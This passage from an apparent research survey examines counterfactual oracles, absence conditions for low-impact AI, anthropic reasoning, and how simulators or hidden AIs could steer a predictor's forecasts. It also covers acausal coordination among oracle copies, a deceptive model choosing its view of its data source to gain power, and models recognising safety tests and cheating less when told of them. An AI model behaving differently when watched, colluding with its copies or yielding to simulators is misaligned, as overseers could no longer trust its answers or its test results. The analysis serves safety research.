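*I*<sub>E</sub> × (*S*(*F*<sub>1</sub>,*o*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *S*(*F*<sub>m</sub>,*o*<sub>m</sub>))

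Grouping related questions this way hides all their answers together, but it can't hide the answer to a question asked later or by another laboratory.

Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its forecast but people still read the other oracle's. If one forecast would change prices, the other oracle takes that change into account, and the first then has to adjust to the second's forecast. They can settle only on a self-consistent forecast.

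Suppose two laboratories forecast the toy company's profit, and each hides one answer in a hundred, using its own random draw. When the first laboratory hides its forecast, people can still see the second's forecast, *b*, in 99 cases out of 100. The first oracle's best answer is therefore

0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6*b*) + 0.01 × 6

and the second oracle's best answer has the same form. Both settle at about 10.39. If people react to two matching forecasts as they would to one, the company makes about 10.43. The laboratories would see their forecasts come almost exactly true, and would have little reason to suspect that the erasures weren't working.

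The laboratories could fix this by sharing one random draw, so that they always hid their answers together. Both oracles would then learn to answer 6. With separate draws, the two laboratories hide their answers together only once in 10,000 questions. Ten laboratories would all hide their answers together only once in a hundred billion billion questions, so no one could train an oracle on those cases.

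### Removing every predictor

Rubi and Johannes conclude that oracles can avoid settling on self-fulfilling forecasts in this way only if they imagine a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. But that world may be too different from ours to be informative. For example, researchers in a world without AI might still produce useful work on AI safety, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying advanced AI. Operators also can't train an oracle on outcomes from that world, because they can hide an answer but can't make oracles impossible, even temporarily.

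It is also unclear what counts as an oracle. Automated trading systems make predictions that can cause a sudden market crash, and human investors can create a bubble without technical help. If the imagined world had no forecasts of any kind, it would have no stock analysts or weather services. Designers would have to choose a definition, and any definition is likely to remove some harmless systems from the imagined world and leave some influential ones in it.

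A less drastic option is to imagine that oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People would have no reason to build a second oracle, because its answers would be unreadable too. The imagined world would keep its data centres and AI companies, so it would look more like ours. But the obstacle would have to be something like a law of nature, because people would repair an ordinary fault or build an oracle that worked. This option also has the same training problem, because no laboratory can hide everyone's answers.

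Rubi and Johannes also suggest replacing the oracle with a simple predictor that gives fixed answers. This stops the regress after one step, because people still get an answer and the stand-in doesn't respond to anything. If the stand-in always predicts a profit of 5, the company makes 7.2, so the oracle answers 7.2. Operators could train the oracle this way by publishing the stand-in's forecast whenever they hid the oracle's, provided readers couldn't tell the two forecasts apart.

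The drawback is that the stand-in influences the answer. If the stand-in predicts 10 instead of 5, the oracle's answer rises from 7.2 to 10.2. Rubi and Johannes warn against giving the oracle any control over the choice of stand-in, but think designers could easily specify one themselves.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* uses pairs of forecasts that are conditional on what people do, which avoids the question of which predictors to remove. If forecasts affect a company's profit only through how much people invest, its profit given an investment of ten million is the same however many oracles have made forecasts. This does not hold if forecasts also affect profit in another way, such as by discouraging staff.

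### A default answer for every equivalent system

Designers could also have an oracle imagine that only the systems that reason as it does are absent. Rubi and Johannes distinguish between causal and acausal oracles. A *causal* oracle identifies with exactly one oracle in the world and takes the other oracles' answers as given. An *acausal* oracle also considers what its choice implies about its copies, its later versions and similar models, since systems that reason alike tend to answer alike. Rubi and Johannes consider acausal oracles more dangerous, because such oracles could cooperate with their past and future copies.

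An oracle would therefore be safer if it counted its copies as itself when imagining the world, but not when choosing an answer. Armstrong has proposed a rule that separates these steps. The oracle first assumes that it will give a default output, such as a blank page, and that every copy, simulation or equivalent program will do the same. It works out what the rest of the world would be like on that assumption. It then holds that world fixed and chooses its own best answer, as if its choice had no connection with what the copies do. The rule is meant to prevent systems that share a way of reasoning from coordinating their answers without communicating.

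If two laboratories run equivalent oracles and the default is a blank page, each oracle assumes that the other publishes nothing, and both answer 6. If the default is a forecast of 6, each assumes that people will read the other's 6, and both answer 7.8. The default therefore works like a stand-in predictor. But if the second laboratory's oracle is not equivalent and publishes a forecast of 10, the first oracle takes that forecast as given and answers 10.2.

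Armstrong acknowledges that this rule makes an oracle reason from a false assumption, since its copies won't give the default output. A system that used the rule would also tend to design successors that didn't use it. The rule needs a definition of "equivalent", because two models might have the same code but different instructions, or different code and nearly identical answers.

### Which programs a universe runs

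Defining equivalence requires first saying when a physical object is running a particular program. This is a difficult philosophical question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* has a section on whether every physical system is computational.

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives a precise definition of what it means for the universe to run a program. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. The definition uses an agent with joint beliefs about the physical world and about what every program would output. These beliefs are a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so they can cover cases where the agent has no idea how likely an output is.

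Suppose a program outputs either "rise" or "fall". Shares have a 90 percent chance of rising if it outputs "rise" and a 30 percent chance if it outputs "fall". These chances differ by 60 percentage points, so under Kosoy and Appel's definition there is at most a 40 percent chance that the universe is not running the program. If the description of the world also includes a printout of the output, "rise" and "fall" can never lead to the same description, so the universe is certainly running the program.

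In an interview with Filan (2022), *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy says this means that the number of copies of an AI is not a well-defined quantity. There is only a fact about whether the universe runs the program with a given input. Two servers in separate rooms might seem to be running two copies, but it is less clear how many copies are running on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one that has thicker wires.

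Removing the program would therefore remove every copy, wherever it was. The definition covers much more than computers. In an example from *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), the universe computes 7 × 9 if somebody enters it into a calculator, works it out in their head or arranges 63 objects in a 7-by-9 grid. By the same reasoning, an analyst who worked through the oracle's program by hand would also be running it.

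Kosoy and Appel's method can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. A closer look at the world could always reveal some small feature that depends on the program, so the method can't rule out that every program is running. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* introduces a "conservative" version without this limit, which in effect starts from the possibilities in which the fewest programs run. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change, but expected it to interfere with learning.

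Another, more basic mismatch is that a low-impact AI needs a world without itself as its baseline, but Kosoy tells Filan that an agent of this kind can more or less ignore any world that doesn't contain it. The framework is better suited to supposing that the program runs and its output is blank, which is the first step of Armstrong's rule. This supposition covers every exact copy, but it affects a rival laboratory's oracle only as far as the agent's beliefs link the two outputs.

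### Reporting a set of answers

Heitzig leaves the oracle in the world and lets people read its answer, but makes the answer a set of probabilities. Let *f*(*C*) be the chance of the event if the oracle announces the set *C*. A reader might take only part of the set seriously, so Heitzig requires that

*C* = {*f*(*C*′) : *C*′ ⊆ *C*}

The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result from people acting on some subset of it, including the empty set, which represents no answer.

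Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, is never empty, and lies inside all the others. The oracle would report this set. It contains a single number if the answer has no effect on the event, and it covers the whole range from 0 to 100 percent only if no smaller set meets the requirement. Heitzig also proves that a computer can approximate the smallest convex set in a finite calculation, giving an answer that is self-consistent to within any chosen margin.

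These proofs assume that people's reactions are known. How a system could learn them is an open question, because only the answer the oracle announces has an observable outcome. Heitzig suggests the rule to Bengio and colleagues, whose software must also choose among self-consistent answers, but notes that their software releases one answer rather than a set.

The smallest set can leave out some self-consistent answers. In one version of the founder's story, her chance of success is 40 percent if the oracle says nothing, and a vague answer moves it back towards that figure. The smallest set then runs from 10 to about 26 percent, with some scattered points up to 40. It excludes 80 and 90 percent, although either would come true if it were the oracle's only answer. A broader rule requires the set to include every self-consistent single answer, which gives a range from 10 to 90 percent. Either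 rule determines what the oracle announces, but the designers have to choose the rule, and Heitzig doesn't settle which is better.

For the toy company, the two ends of Heitzig's range correspond to different absence conditions. 6 is the answer if nobody reads any forecast, and 10.5 is where the replacement regress ends. The answers for one replacement, two replacements and so on lie in between. Heitzig doesn't make this comparison, but it holds because both calculations start from the no-answer forecast and repeatedly update it. An oracle can report the range without determining how many replacements people would build.

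The oracle's designers still have to decide what "no answer" means. Suppose a rival oracle has already published a forecast of 10.5, and people rely on it whenever this oracle gives no answer. The no-answer forecast is then 10.5, and the range shrinks to that one figure. If the designers imagine that the rival gives no answer either, the range runs from 6 to 10.5 again.

### Absent systems and reference classes

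Choosing which systems to imagine absent resembles choosing a reference class for SSA. Both are decisions about which systems count as "me", and both can change a baseline without any new evidence about the world. In the blackout example, adding 1,000 humans to the reference class raised the baseline from 0.108 to 0.768. In the toy company example, removing one oracle instead of all of them can raise the baseline from 6 to nearly 10.5.

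Kosoy's view that the number of copies has no meaning affects both choices. On this view, a company's 1,000 instances with identical inputs count for no more than a laboratory's single instance, so the blackout baseline stays at 0.108, as it does under FNC when the instances have identical evidence. The view also implies that an AI can't imagine one of those instances absent while the others keep running, because they are all the same program with the same input.

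The systems in an AI's reference class don't have to be the same ones designers remove from the baseline. An AI might include humans in its reference class, but no designer would want the baseline to be a world without people. Designers might also need to remove a simple trading program because its forecasts move prices, though few people would call it an observer.

Designers also have a clearer basis for deciding which systems to remove from the imagined world, because they know what the absence condition is for. The two laboratories' oracles reach a self-fulfilling forecast because each responds to the other. An analyst who will publish a forecast of 8 whatever the oracles say doesn't cause this problem. An oracle can leave the analyst in the imagined world and answer 9, the only accurate answer if nobody reads its own forecast. So the systems to remove are those whose forecasts would change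 in response to the oracle's, including any replacement that people would build. Laboratories could test for some of these by hiding different groups of answers and checking which other forecasts change. No such experiment could settle the reference class, because nobody can vary which observer an AI is.

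## Why rare absence conditions point to strange worlds

After choosing which systems to imagine absent, designers must still decide how often the absence should actually happen. They want it to be rare, because people can't benefit from a low-impact AI that is switched off or from an oracle's answers that nobody reads.

The formula for conditional probability works even when the condition is rare, but things other than an unstable gas can also block a signal. The less often the gas blocks a signal, the more likely a blocked signal has some other cause.

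### The odds of tampering

Let *t* be the prior chance that somebody tampers with the switch, *q* the chance that a tamperer blocks the signal, and *e* the chance that the gas blocks it when nobody tampers. Tampering and a blocked signal occur together with probability *tq*. An honest blockage has probability (1 − *t*)*e*. Once the signal is blocked, the odds of tampering against no tampering are therefore

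*tq* : (1 − *t*)*e*

To see how much *e* matters, suppose that *t* is 0.0001 and *q* is 0.5. Suppose also that anyone who sabotages the AI is probably attacking other systems too, which raises the chance that the stock exchange stays closed the next day from the usual 1 percent to 50 percent. We made up these numbers for illustration.

| Honest chance of a blocked signal (*e*) | Chance of tampering, given a blocked signal | Baseline chance of a closed exchange |
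|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 83% | 42% |
| 1 in a million | 98% | 49% |

With *e* at one in a million, the imagined world without the AI is almost always a world under attack. A harmless AI leaves the exchange with its usual 1 percent chance of closing, so its measured impact is 0.48. With *μ* at 10, the AI loses 4.8 points. An AI that closed the exchange half the time would match the baseline and lose almost nothing. The careless engineers in the earlier example distorted the baseline in the same way, but less.

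On these figures, tampering and honest failure are equally likely when *e* is about one in 20,000. To keep the chance of tampering below 1 percent, designers would need honest failures to occur about once in 200 attempts.

One might reply that most surprising failures have dull causes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a predictor given an unlikely observation might infer some unmentioned difference in the world that makes it less strange, which would limit how weird the predictions get. Suppose a loose connection, which would block the signal half the time, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being present. With *e* at one in a million, the chance of tampering given a blocked signal then falls from 98 percent to 9 percent, and the baseline chance of a closed exchange falls to about 5 percent. That is a big improvement, but the gas now accounts for only about one blocked signal in 550. The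 designers chose the gas because it is unrelated to the rest of the world, whereas a loose connection might well be a sign of something wider, such as a laboratory that cuts corners.

### How people react to the failure

The engineers in the imagined world can make these calculations too. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that if the AI failed to start, people would probably question their own probability estimates. They might search the building for a saboteur or halt other projects. The baseline would then include a security scare even when the gas was to blame.

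In the LessWrong post *humans get different counterfactuals*, Armstrong proposes sending the signal through two stages. The first lets it through 99 percent of the time, and the second blocks it only with a tiny probability *ε*. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, so if the AI doesn't start, they blame the first stage with about 1 − 100*ε* confidence. If *ε* is one in a million, they are 99.99 percent sure they have seen a one-in-a-hundred failure. They will also have planned for a failure that common, perhaps by committing not to try again immediately. The AI, however, defines its baseline by the second stage.

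This calms the people in the imagined world, but the AI still conditions on a one-in-a-million event. With the same *t* and *q* for the second stage, it should still be 98 percent sure of tampering there. If it conditioned on a blockage at the first stage instead, that figure would fall to 0.5 percent, and the second stage would have no purpose. The simpler fix is to accept that the AI will fail to start once in a hundred attempts.

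### A floor on how unlikely a condition can be

Hubinger and colleagues worry more about a hidden AI than about a human saboteur. In their example, an exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer in 2022. Similarly, if a user asks a predictor to continue a document that solves a very hard research problem, the predictor may assign a low probability to people having solved it and predict what a powerful AI would have written.

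A predictor can't rule out that a powerful, malicious AI already exists. Hubinger and colleagues assume that such an AI could fake any observation a user might condition on, which makes *q* almost 1. Suppose the predictor gives the hidden AI a probability of one in a thousand. If a user then conditions on something that would otherwise happen once in a thousand times, the hidden AI becomes about as likely as not. If the condition is rarer still, the hidden AI becomes the main explanation. It is therefore unsafe to use a condition that is less probable than the predictor's initial credence in a hidden AI.

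Setting *q* near 1 is a strong assumption, because the hidden AI would have to know which observation the user will choose and have some reason to fake it. Few hidden AIs would bother to stop a particular spam filter from starting, for example. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller *q* lowers the floor. The floor could still be high, because uncertainty about what other laboratories have built could by itself lead a predictor to rate a hidden AI as quite likely.

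The floor also depends on the predictor's probability estimates, which users may not know. Hubinger and colleagues consider asking for a world in which a nuclear war has held back AI. A user might think such a war fairly likely, while the predictor, which has a better model of international politics, assigns it an extremely low probability. The user would then unknowingly set a condition below the floor. Users can guard against this for future events by first asking the predictor how likely they are, but this is harder for an altered version of the present.

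Conditions also become rarer when they are combined. Hubinger and colleagues warn against feeding a predicted year of research back in as though it already existed, because a year's work is even less likely to appear overnight than to be done in a year. The laboratories that each hide one forecast in a hundred using separate random draws have a similar problem, since each added laboratory makes it a hundred times rarer for all the answers to be hidden at once. With the illustrative *t* and *q*, and an intruder able to hide every answer, the chance that hidden answers are due to tampering rises from 0.5 percent for one laboratory to 33 percent when two have all their answers hidden and 98 percent when three do. A shared draw keeps the chance at 0.5 percent, which is another reason to use a shared draw.

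### Committing to a random draw

People don't usually ignore a machine that makes excellent predictions, so a predictor told to suppose that everyone ignored its answer may infer that something has gone badly wrong. Hubinger and colleagues fear it would infer that a deceptive AI had already taken control.

One proposal is for people to commit in advance to letting a true random number generator, such as a quantum device, decide whether they look at the predictor's answer. The predictor should know about this commitment. The user then asks the predictor to suppose that people made the commitment and that the device produced the number for "ignore". People in the imagined world have an ordinary reason for ignoring the answer, and only the number is unusual.

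A commitment of this kind raises *e* in the formula, because people will ignore the answer as often as the device requires. It should also lower *q*, because even a very capable AI can't influence a truly random event. If *q* were one in 10,000 instead of one half, and *e* were one in a million, the chance of tampering would be only 1 percent.

But Hubinger and colleagues doubt that the proposal works in practice. Such a predictor conditions on observations, so it can condition only on the device appearing to produce the number. A hidden AI might have hacked the device or tricked people into trusting one that was never random. If it could do so half the time, *q* would again be one half, however random a genuine device would be. They also think that a very unlikely number could convince people in the imagined world that they were in a simulation. They are generally pessimistic about conditioning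 a predictor on people ignoring its output, and somewhat more hopeful about conditioning on a world without powerful AI.

Operators of an oracle can also guard against tampering by counting erasures. If *e* is one in a million, 100,000 questions should produce about 0.1 honest erasures. With the illustrative *t* and *q*, tampering would add about five, which the operators would be unlikely to miss. If *e* is one in a hundred, those five would be hard to detect among 1,000 honest erasures, but they would also have little effect on the baseline. Operators who switch on a low-impact AI only once cannot use this check.

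### Supposing the absence without a cause

An AI that follows Pearl's steps sets the signal to "blocked" by supposition, so it does not infer tampering. It still considers sabotage very unlikely and still gives a closed exchange its baseline probability of about 1 percent.

Oracles can use the same approach. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* represents the counterfactual oracle with a *twin network*, a diagram that sets the actual world beside a version in which nobody reads the answer. Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle whose erasures happen only in its *planning world*, the world model it uses to choose an answer. Its users never lose an answer, and nobody has to decide how rare real erasures should be.

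This deals with what a blocked signal implies about the past, but not with how people respond to it. The engineers in the imagined world don't know that the AI has set the signal by supposition. They see a one-in-a-million failure and may still panic.

Holtman describes an agent with an input terminal through which people can correct its goals. To remove any reason for the agent to seize the terminal, its designers have it plan in an imagined world where later signals from the terminal make no difference. In simulations, the people in that world physically attacked the agent because they had no working terminal, and this had complex effects on the agent's real-world behavior. Holtman also considers giving the imagined people powerful weapons to deter an agent from starting a fight, but warns that this could make an agent with such a terminal more dangerous in reality.

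Armstrong's two stages would help here, since the engineers would blame a routine failure and not infer sabotage. The AI could still infer it, though, and the causal calculation prevents only the AI from doing so.

Imaginary erasures also produce no results to learn from. Holtman points out that a model of the world can fit every observation so far and still be wrong about actions nobody has tried. For example, a giant table of past observations would fit perfectly but be useless for anything new. Holtman expects a preference for simpler models to prevent most such errors, especially if the data include some random experiments. Real erasures are experiments of this kind, because they show what happens when people don't get an answer. Designers therefore have a reason to keep some real erasures even if the oracle reasons causally.

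### Whether the AI can tell which answers count

Real erasures give an oracle a reason to answer truthfully only if it can't tell beforehand that people will read its answer. If it knows they will, every answer earns zero reward, so it has no incentive to choose the true one.

Partial clues do less damage, at least in theory. Suppose erasure happens once in a hundred questions, and a slight delay precedes 90 percent of erasures but only 1 percent of other episodes. An oracle should put the chance of erasure at about 48 percent if it notices a delay, and at about one in a thousand if it doesn't. Its best answer is still its true expectation given erasure, because a small chance of a score is better than none. But if training has produced a system with some other goal, that system can infer from the missing delay that it can pursue its goal at little risk.

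If the draw comes after the oracle has answered, there should be no delay to notice. The question itself could still reveal that it isn't in the draw. An automatic system can't score an answer about whether a policy is wise, so the operators can't usefully include that question. They may also exempt urgent questions because they need the answers. An oracle could recognise both kinds from the wording and infer that nobody would score its reply.

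Current models often recognise when people are testing them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model recognised a web-research test and decrypted its answers. At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use, and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and a wrong description had the opposite effect to a right one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside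 experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which a single line telling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent. These were all staged tests, which a model may recognise from their content. Random erasure uses ordinary questions, so it removes that clue, but only for the questions that operators are willing to leave unanswered.

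## Steering the baseline with copies and simulations

An AI that can't tell a staged test from ordinary use may also be unable to rule out that somebody created it as a copy of another AI in order to influence the original. In the best-known example of this kind of influence, the target is a human.

### A threat to a duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), Elga imagines a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which he knows never lies. The message says that the Force has made a duplicate of him, called Dup, and put Dup in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's exactly, so both are reading this message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders and torture him if he doesn't.

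Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, even though only his duplicate, Dup, has been threatened. The two have exactly the same experiences, so Dr. Evil should think there is an even chance that he is Dup, and his plans aren't worth that risk. He can't use his memories of growing up as Dr. Evil to rule this out, because Dup has them too.

Elga's principle of indifference applies only to observers in the same possible world. It doesn't imply a 50 percent chance that you are a brain in a vat, since a world containing such a brain is different from the one you believe you're in. Within a single world, SSA and SIA agree with Elga, because both divide the world's probability equally among the observers who share your evidence.

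Elga defends the even split with a thought experiment in which researchers duplicate a sleeping man, Al, and toss a coin that has a 10 percent chance of landing heads. If they wake both men, the coin has no bearing on which man is Al. If they instead wake only Al on heads and only the duplicate on tails, Elga argues that whoever wakes should still give heads 10 percent, because someone was going to wake with these experiences either way, so he has learned nothing about the coin. If *a* is the chance that he is Al when both men wake, then learning that only one woke leaves a weight of 0.1*a* on heads and Al, and 0.9(1 − *a*) on tails and the duplicate. Heads has a 10 percent chance only if these weights are in the ratio 1 to 9, which requires *a* to be 1/2.

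In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson replies that Elga treats ignorance as if it were a known chance. A roulette player has good reason to give each slot a probability of 1 in 37, but nobody has good reason to give an exact probability to a nuclear attack on an American city this century. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil's uncertainty about whether he is Dup is more like the second case. Dr. Evil could treat the two possibilities alike by giving each a range of probabilities, such as 20 to 80 percent.

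Weatherson also rejects the claim that Al learns nothing about the coin. Suppose a man rolls a die and bets on whichever of six horses matches the roll. You know nothing about the horses, and you give a roll of 2 a probability of 1 in 6. Then you hear that he won, so he rolled a 2 if and only if horse 2 won. Your probability for a roll of 2 is now as vague as your opinion of horse 2. Similarly, Al learns on waking that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al.

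Another objection is that if there are infinitely many numbered duplicates, the principle requires each one to assign probability zero to having any particular number. Each duplicate certainly has a number, so the standard rules of probability require these probabilities to add up to 1, but they add up to 0.

Even if Weatherson is right, the threat could still work. If a villain fears torture and puts his chance of being Dup between 20 and 80 percent, he might well surrender even at 20 percent. Vague probabilities would make his decision harder to predict but would not protect him from the people who made the duplicate.

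Elga is uneasy about another consequence, that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with brains in the same state as his own, each of which would be tortured if it surrendered. With 998 of them, he would be 99.8 percent sure that he was one of those brains, and he would refuse to surrender. The Defense Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions.

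### When the copies are only a possibility

Dr. Evil knows that a duplicate exists, but an AI might only suspect that it has simulated copies. In that case, the choice of principle matters a great deal. In our own example, an AI assigns a prior probability of 0.001 to a world in which someone runs a million simulated copies of it, all with its exact evidence, and 0.999 to a world that contains only the real AI.

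Under SIA, the world without simulations has a weight of 0.999 × 1, or 0.999. The world with simulations has a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,001, or 1,000.001, of which 1,000 belongs to the simulated copies. The AI's credence that it is simulated is therefore

1,000 / (0.999 + 1,000.001) ≈ 0.999

Under SSA with only AI instances in the reference class, the two worlds keep their weights of 0.999 and 0.001. Almost everyone in the second world is simulated, so the credence is

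0.001 × 1,000,000 / 1,000,001 ≈ 0.001

Suppose the AI is a counterfactual oracle forecasting the toy company's profit, which is 6 if nobody reads a forecast. The simulators want it to answer 50, so in every simulation they make the automatic system record a profit of 50 after an erasure. If erasures are equally common in the simulations and in reality, the oracle's best answer is an average of 50 and 6, weighted by its credence that it is simulated.

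| Principle | Credence in being simulated | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 0.999 | 49.96 |
| SSA, AI instances only | 0.001 | 6.04 |
| SSA, AI instances and 1,000 humans | 0.500 | 28.01 |
| SSA, AI instances and eight billion humans | 0.999 | 49.96 |
| FNC, identical copies | 0.001 | 6.04 |

Giving the real oracle a random six-digit code would not protect it under FNC. The simulators could give each of their million copies a different code, so one would be sure to match the real oracle's. The credence would then rise from 0.001 to 0.999.

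SSA with a narrow reference class protects the oracle only while it thinks simulators are unlikely. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) considers an early general AI that includes only such AIs in its reference class but expects people to simulate many of them. That AI should conclude that it is probably simulated. Even a small credence in being simulated is dangerous if the answer has no upper limit. If the simulators recorded a profit of a million, an oracle with a credence of 0.001 would answer about 1,006. Questions about probabilities are safer, because the same credence can change an answer between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001.

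A low-impact AI's beliefs about what simulators would do if its switch-on signal failed can distort its measure of its own impact. Suppose it expects them to close the stock exchange 98 percent of the time. Under SIA, its baseline chance of a closure rises from 1 percent to about 97.9 percent. If the AI then shut down the internet, which also gives a 98 percent chance of closure, it would measure almost no impact.

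Elga's brain race could happen here too. If a second party ran another million copies and recorded a loss of 38 in each, the average across all the simulations would return to 6. But nobody would want an oracle's accuracy to depend on rival simulators offsetting each other.

### Anthropic capture

An AI that had taken over might spare humanity if it thought it was in a simulation designed to test it. People have often raised this as a possible defence, and *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea in AI safety to a message Rolf Nelson posted to a discussion list in 2007. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* later called it *anthropic capture*. Here the term means that a predictor thinks its data may come from a simulation, so whoever runs simulations can steer its predictions.

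*Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) warns that a remote superintelligence could simulate so many AIs similar to one on Earth that a simulation became the most likely explanation of what the AI on Earth observes. The simulations send no signal to Earth, so the AI has to work out for itself that such simulators might exist and what they would want. This attack, which the article calls *probable environment hacking*, therefore depends on the AI trying to model distant superintelligences, which a less capable or less curious system might never do.

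Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a predictor could be captured. It might assign a high prior probability to its data coming from a simulation, perhaps because it expects a future AI to run many simulations of it. It would then believe its data was simulated whatever users told it to suppose. Or it might start out thinking a simulation unlikely, but come to suspect one when users ask it to suppose something improbable that a simulation could easily arrange, such as a lucky result from a random number generator.

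The toy company shows how the second way works. Suppose the oracle uses SSA with the narrow reference class, so its credence in being simulated is 0.001, but the simulators hide every answer. If real operators hide one answer in a hundred, then supposing that an erasure has happened raises that credence to

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.091

and the oracle answers 10.0. If real erasures happen once in a million questions, the credence rises to 0.999 and the answer to 49.96. A rare absence condition therefore removes the protection that the narrow reference class gave.

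Hubinger and colleagues don't think further conditions would help, because anything a user asks the predictor to suppose could also happen in a simulation. Asking about the past helps against a hidden AI on Earth but not against simulators, who can choose any year. Users could stick to likely conditions, which at least wouldn't make a simulation seem more likely, but they would lose much of their ability to ask about worlds unlike our own.

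*Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes a view its author has since partly abandoned, that this may not be an attack at all, because if good reasoning implies that the AI is probably in a simulation, people should presumably believe the same and welcome its advice. A story in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* shows why people and an AI might disagree. Humanity asks an oracle whether the human president will be happier in ten years if humanity fights a neighbouring alien civilisation or gives in to the aliens' demands. War looks better by any normal calculation. But the oracle reasons that simulating an oracle at such a moment would take few resources, and that most simulators probably have values closer to the aliens'. These simulators would show it a satisfied president if it favoured giving in, so it predicts that giving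 in will make the president happier.

A farmer whose planet goes to the aliens objects that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. His objection is reasonable, because a simulation that uses little compute might contain only the oracle and its observations. There could be a million simulated oracles for every simulated farmer, so under SIA he and the oracle should assign very different probabilities to being simulated.

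According to the post, the people in the story asked for the wrong thing. They wanted to know which choice would do more good, and their choice matters far more if their world is real. In our example, SIA makes simulation about 1,000 times more likely than reality. If the decision would affect a million times as much in reality as in a simulation, the real case still deserves about 1,000 times as much weight. *Achilles Heels* likewise notes that an AI with unlimited ambitions might ignore the possibility of a simulation, because it has far more to gain if its world is real.

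An oracle scored on accuracy doesn't weigh stakes in this way, because a correct forecast earns the same score in a simulation as in reality. Designers could make it care about the consequences, but it would then have goals of its own, which they hoped to avoid by building a predictor. Hubinger and colleagues have the same reservation about a model that refuses on principle to give in to simulators, as a person might refuse to pay a blackmailer. They think designers would probably have to train something more like an agent to get that behaviour.

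### One physical data source or any possible source

Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" for whatever process turns the world into a predictor's data. For a language model, the camera includes the websites people wrote and the software that collected their text. They contrast two ways a predictor could represent this process.

A predictor could be tied to a physical source, such as whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. It might be unsure of some details, but it would consider only physical sources in the actual world. If its understanding was correct, simulators could not steer its predictions, because a simulated website is a different source from the one it predicts. Asked about the toy company, it would answer 6 no matter how many simulations it thought someone was running.

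The other kind of predictor doesn't know what produced its data, so it considers many possible processes, including simulations, and predicts what each would produce next. The extreme case is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. Simulators could steer such a predictor without making copies. As the post about the alien war explains, they could run a single simulation at a place in their universe that is very easy to describe, which would give that simulation a high prior probability. Rules that ignore the number of identical copies would therefore not protect this predictor.

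No real system can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because it is uncomputable, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that computable approximations exist. Its relevance here depends on whether training would produce a system that approximates it closely enough to consider simulators.

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that training might produce a predictor that treats its source as unknown, because that is probably the simplest kind and training tends to favour simple solutions. A predictor that rules out simulated sources has to contain extra information to do so. A model can do well in training without accounting for simulations, so it might never use any capacity on them. But if it learns a general method of searching for explanations, that search will include simulations as a side effect.

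Making the predictor's idea of its source more specific is also risky. Hubinger and colleagues worry that one of the simplest models that rule out simulated sources is a deceptive one, which works out as it goes along which idea of its source would gain it the most power. They suggest collecting training data as straightforwardly as possible, so that the correct source is easy to represent. They think designers would need to look inside the model to be confident of the result.

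These arguments are theoretical, and Hubinger and colleagues' observations of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, are only loosely related to them. In one case, the model ended an article about the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer", although it gave a human name when asked for the author at the start. A version of GPT-3.5 also often judged newspaper articles inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But it was inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July.

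These results suggest that the model drew crude conclusions about where text came from, though its later training might explain why it mentioned an AI writer. More recent evidence that models recognise safety tests is stronger, because it shows they can treat the origin of their inputs as an open question. But a laboratory's test is still a source in the physical world, and none of this evidence shows a model changing a forecast because of what distant simulators might want.

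### Telling an oracle which one it is

A system's uncertainty about its identity can matter even if the system has no unusual views about decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges each option only by what that option would cause, not by what it implies about the agent's copies. Armstrong's default-output rule relies on this for its last step.

In 2019, Armstrong pointed out a weakness in his own rule. An oracle that doesn't know which copy it is might consider what policy would be best for all the copies. It could then coordinate with them even if it follows causal decision theory. He proposed telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, at this time, answering this question, and that if it isn't, it should behave as if it were.

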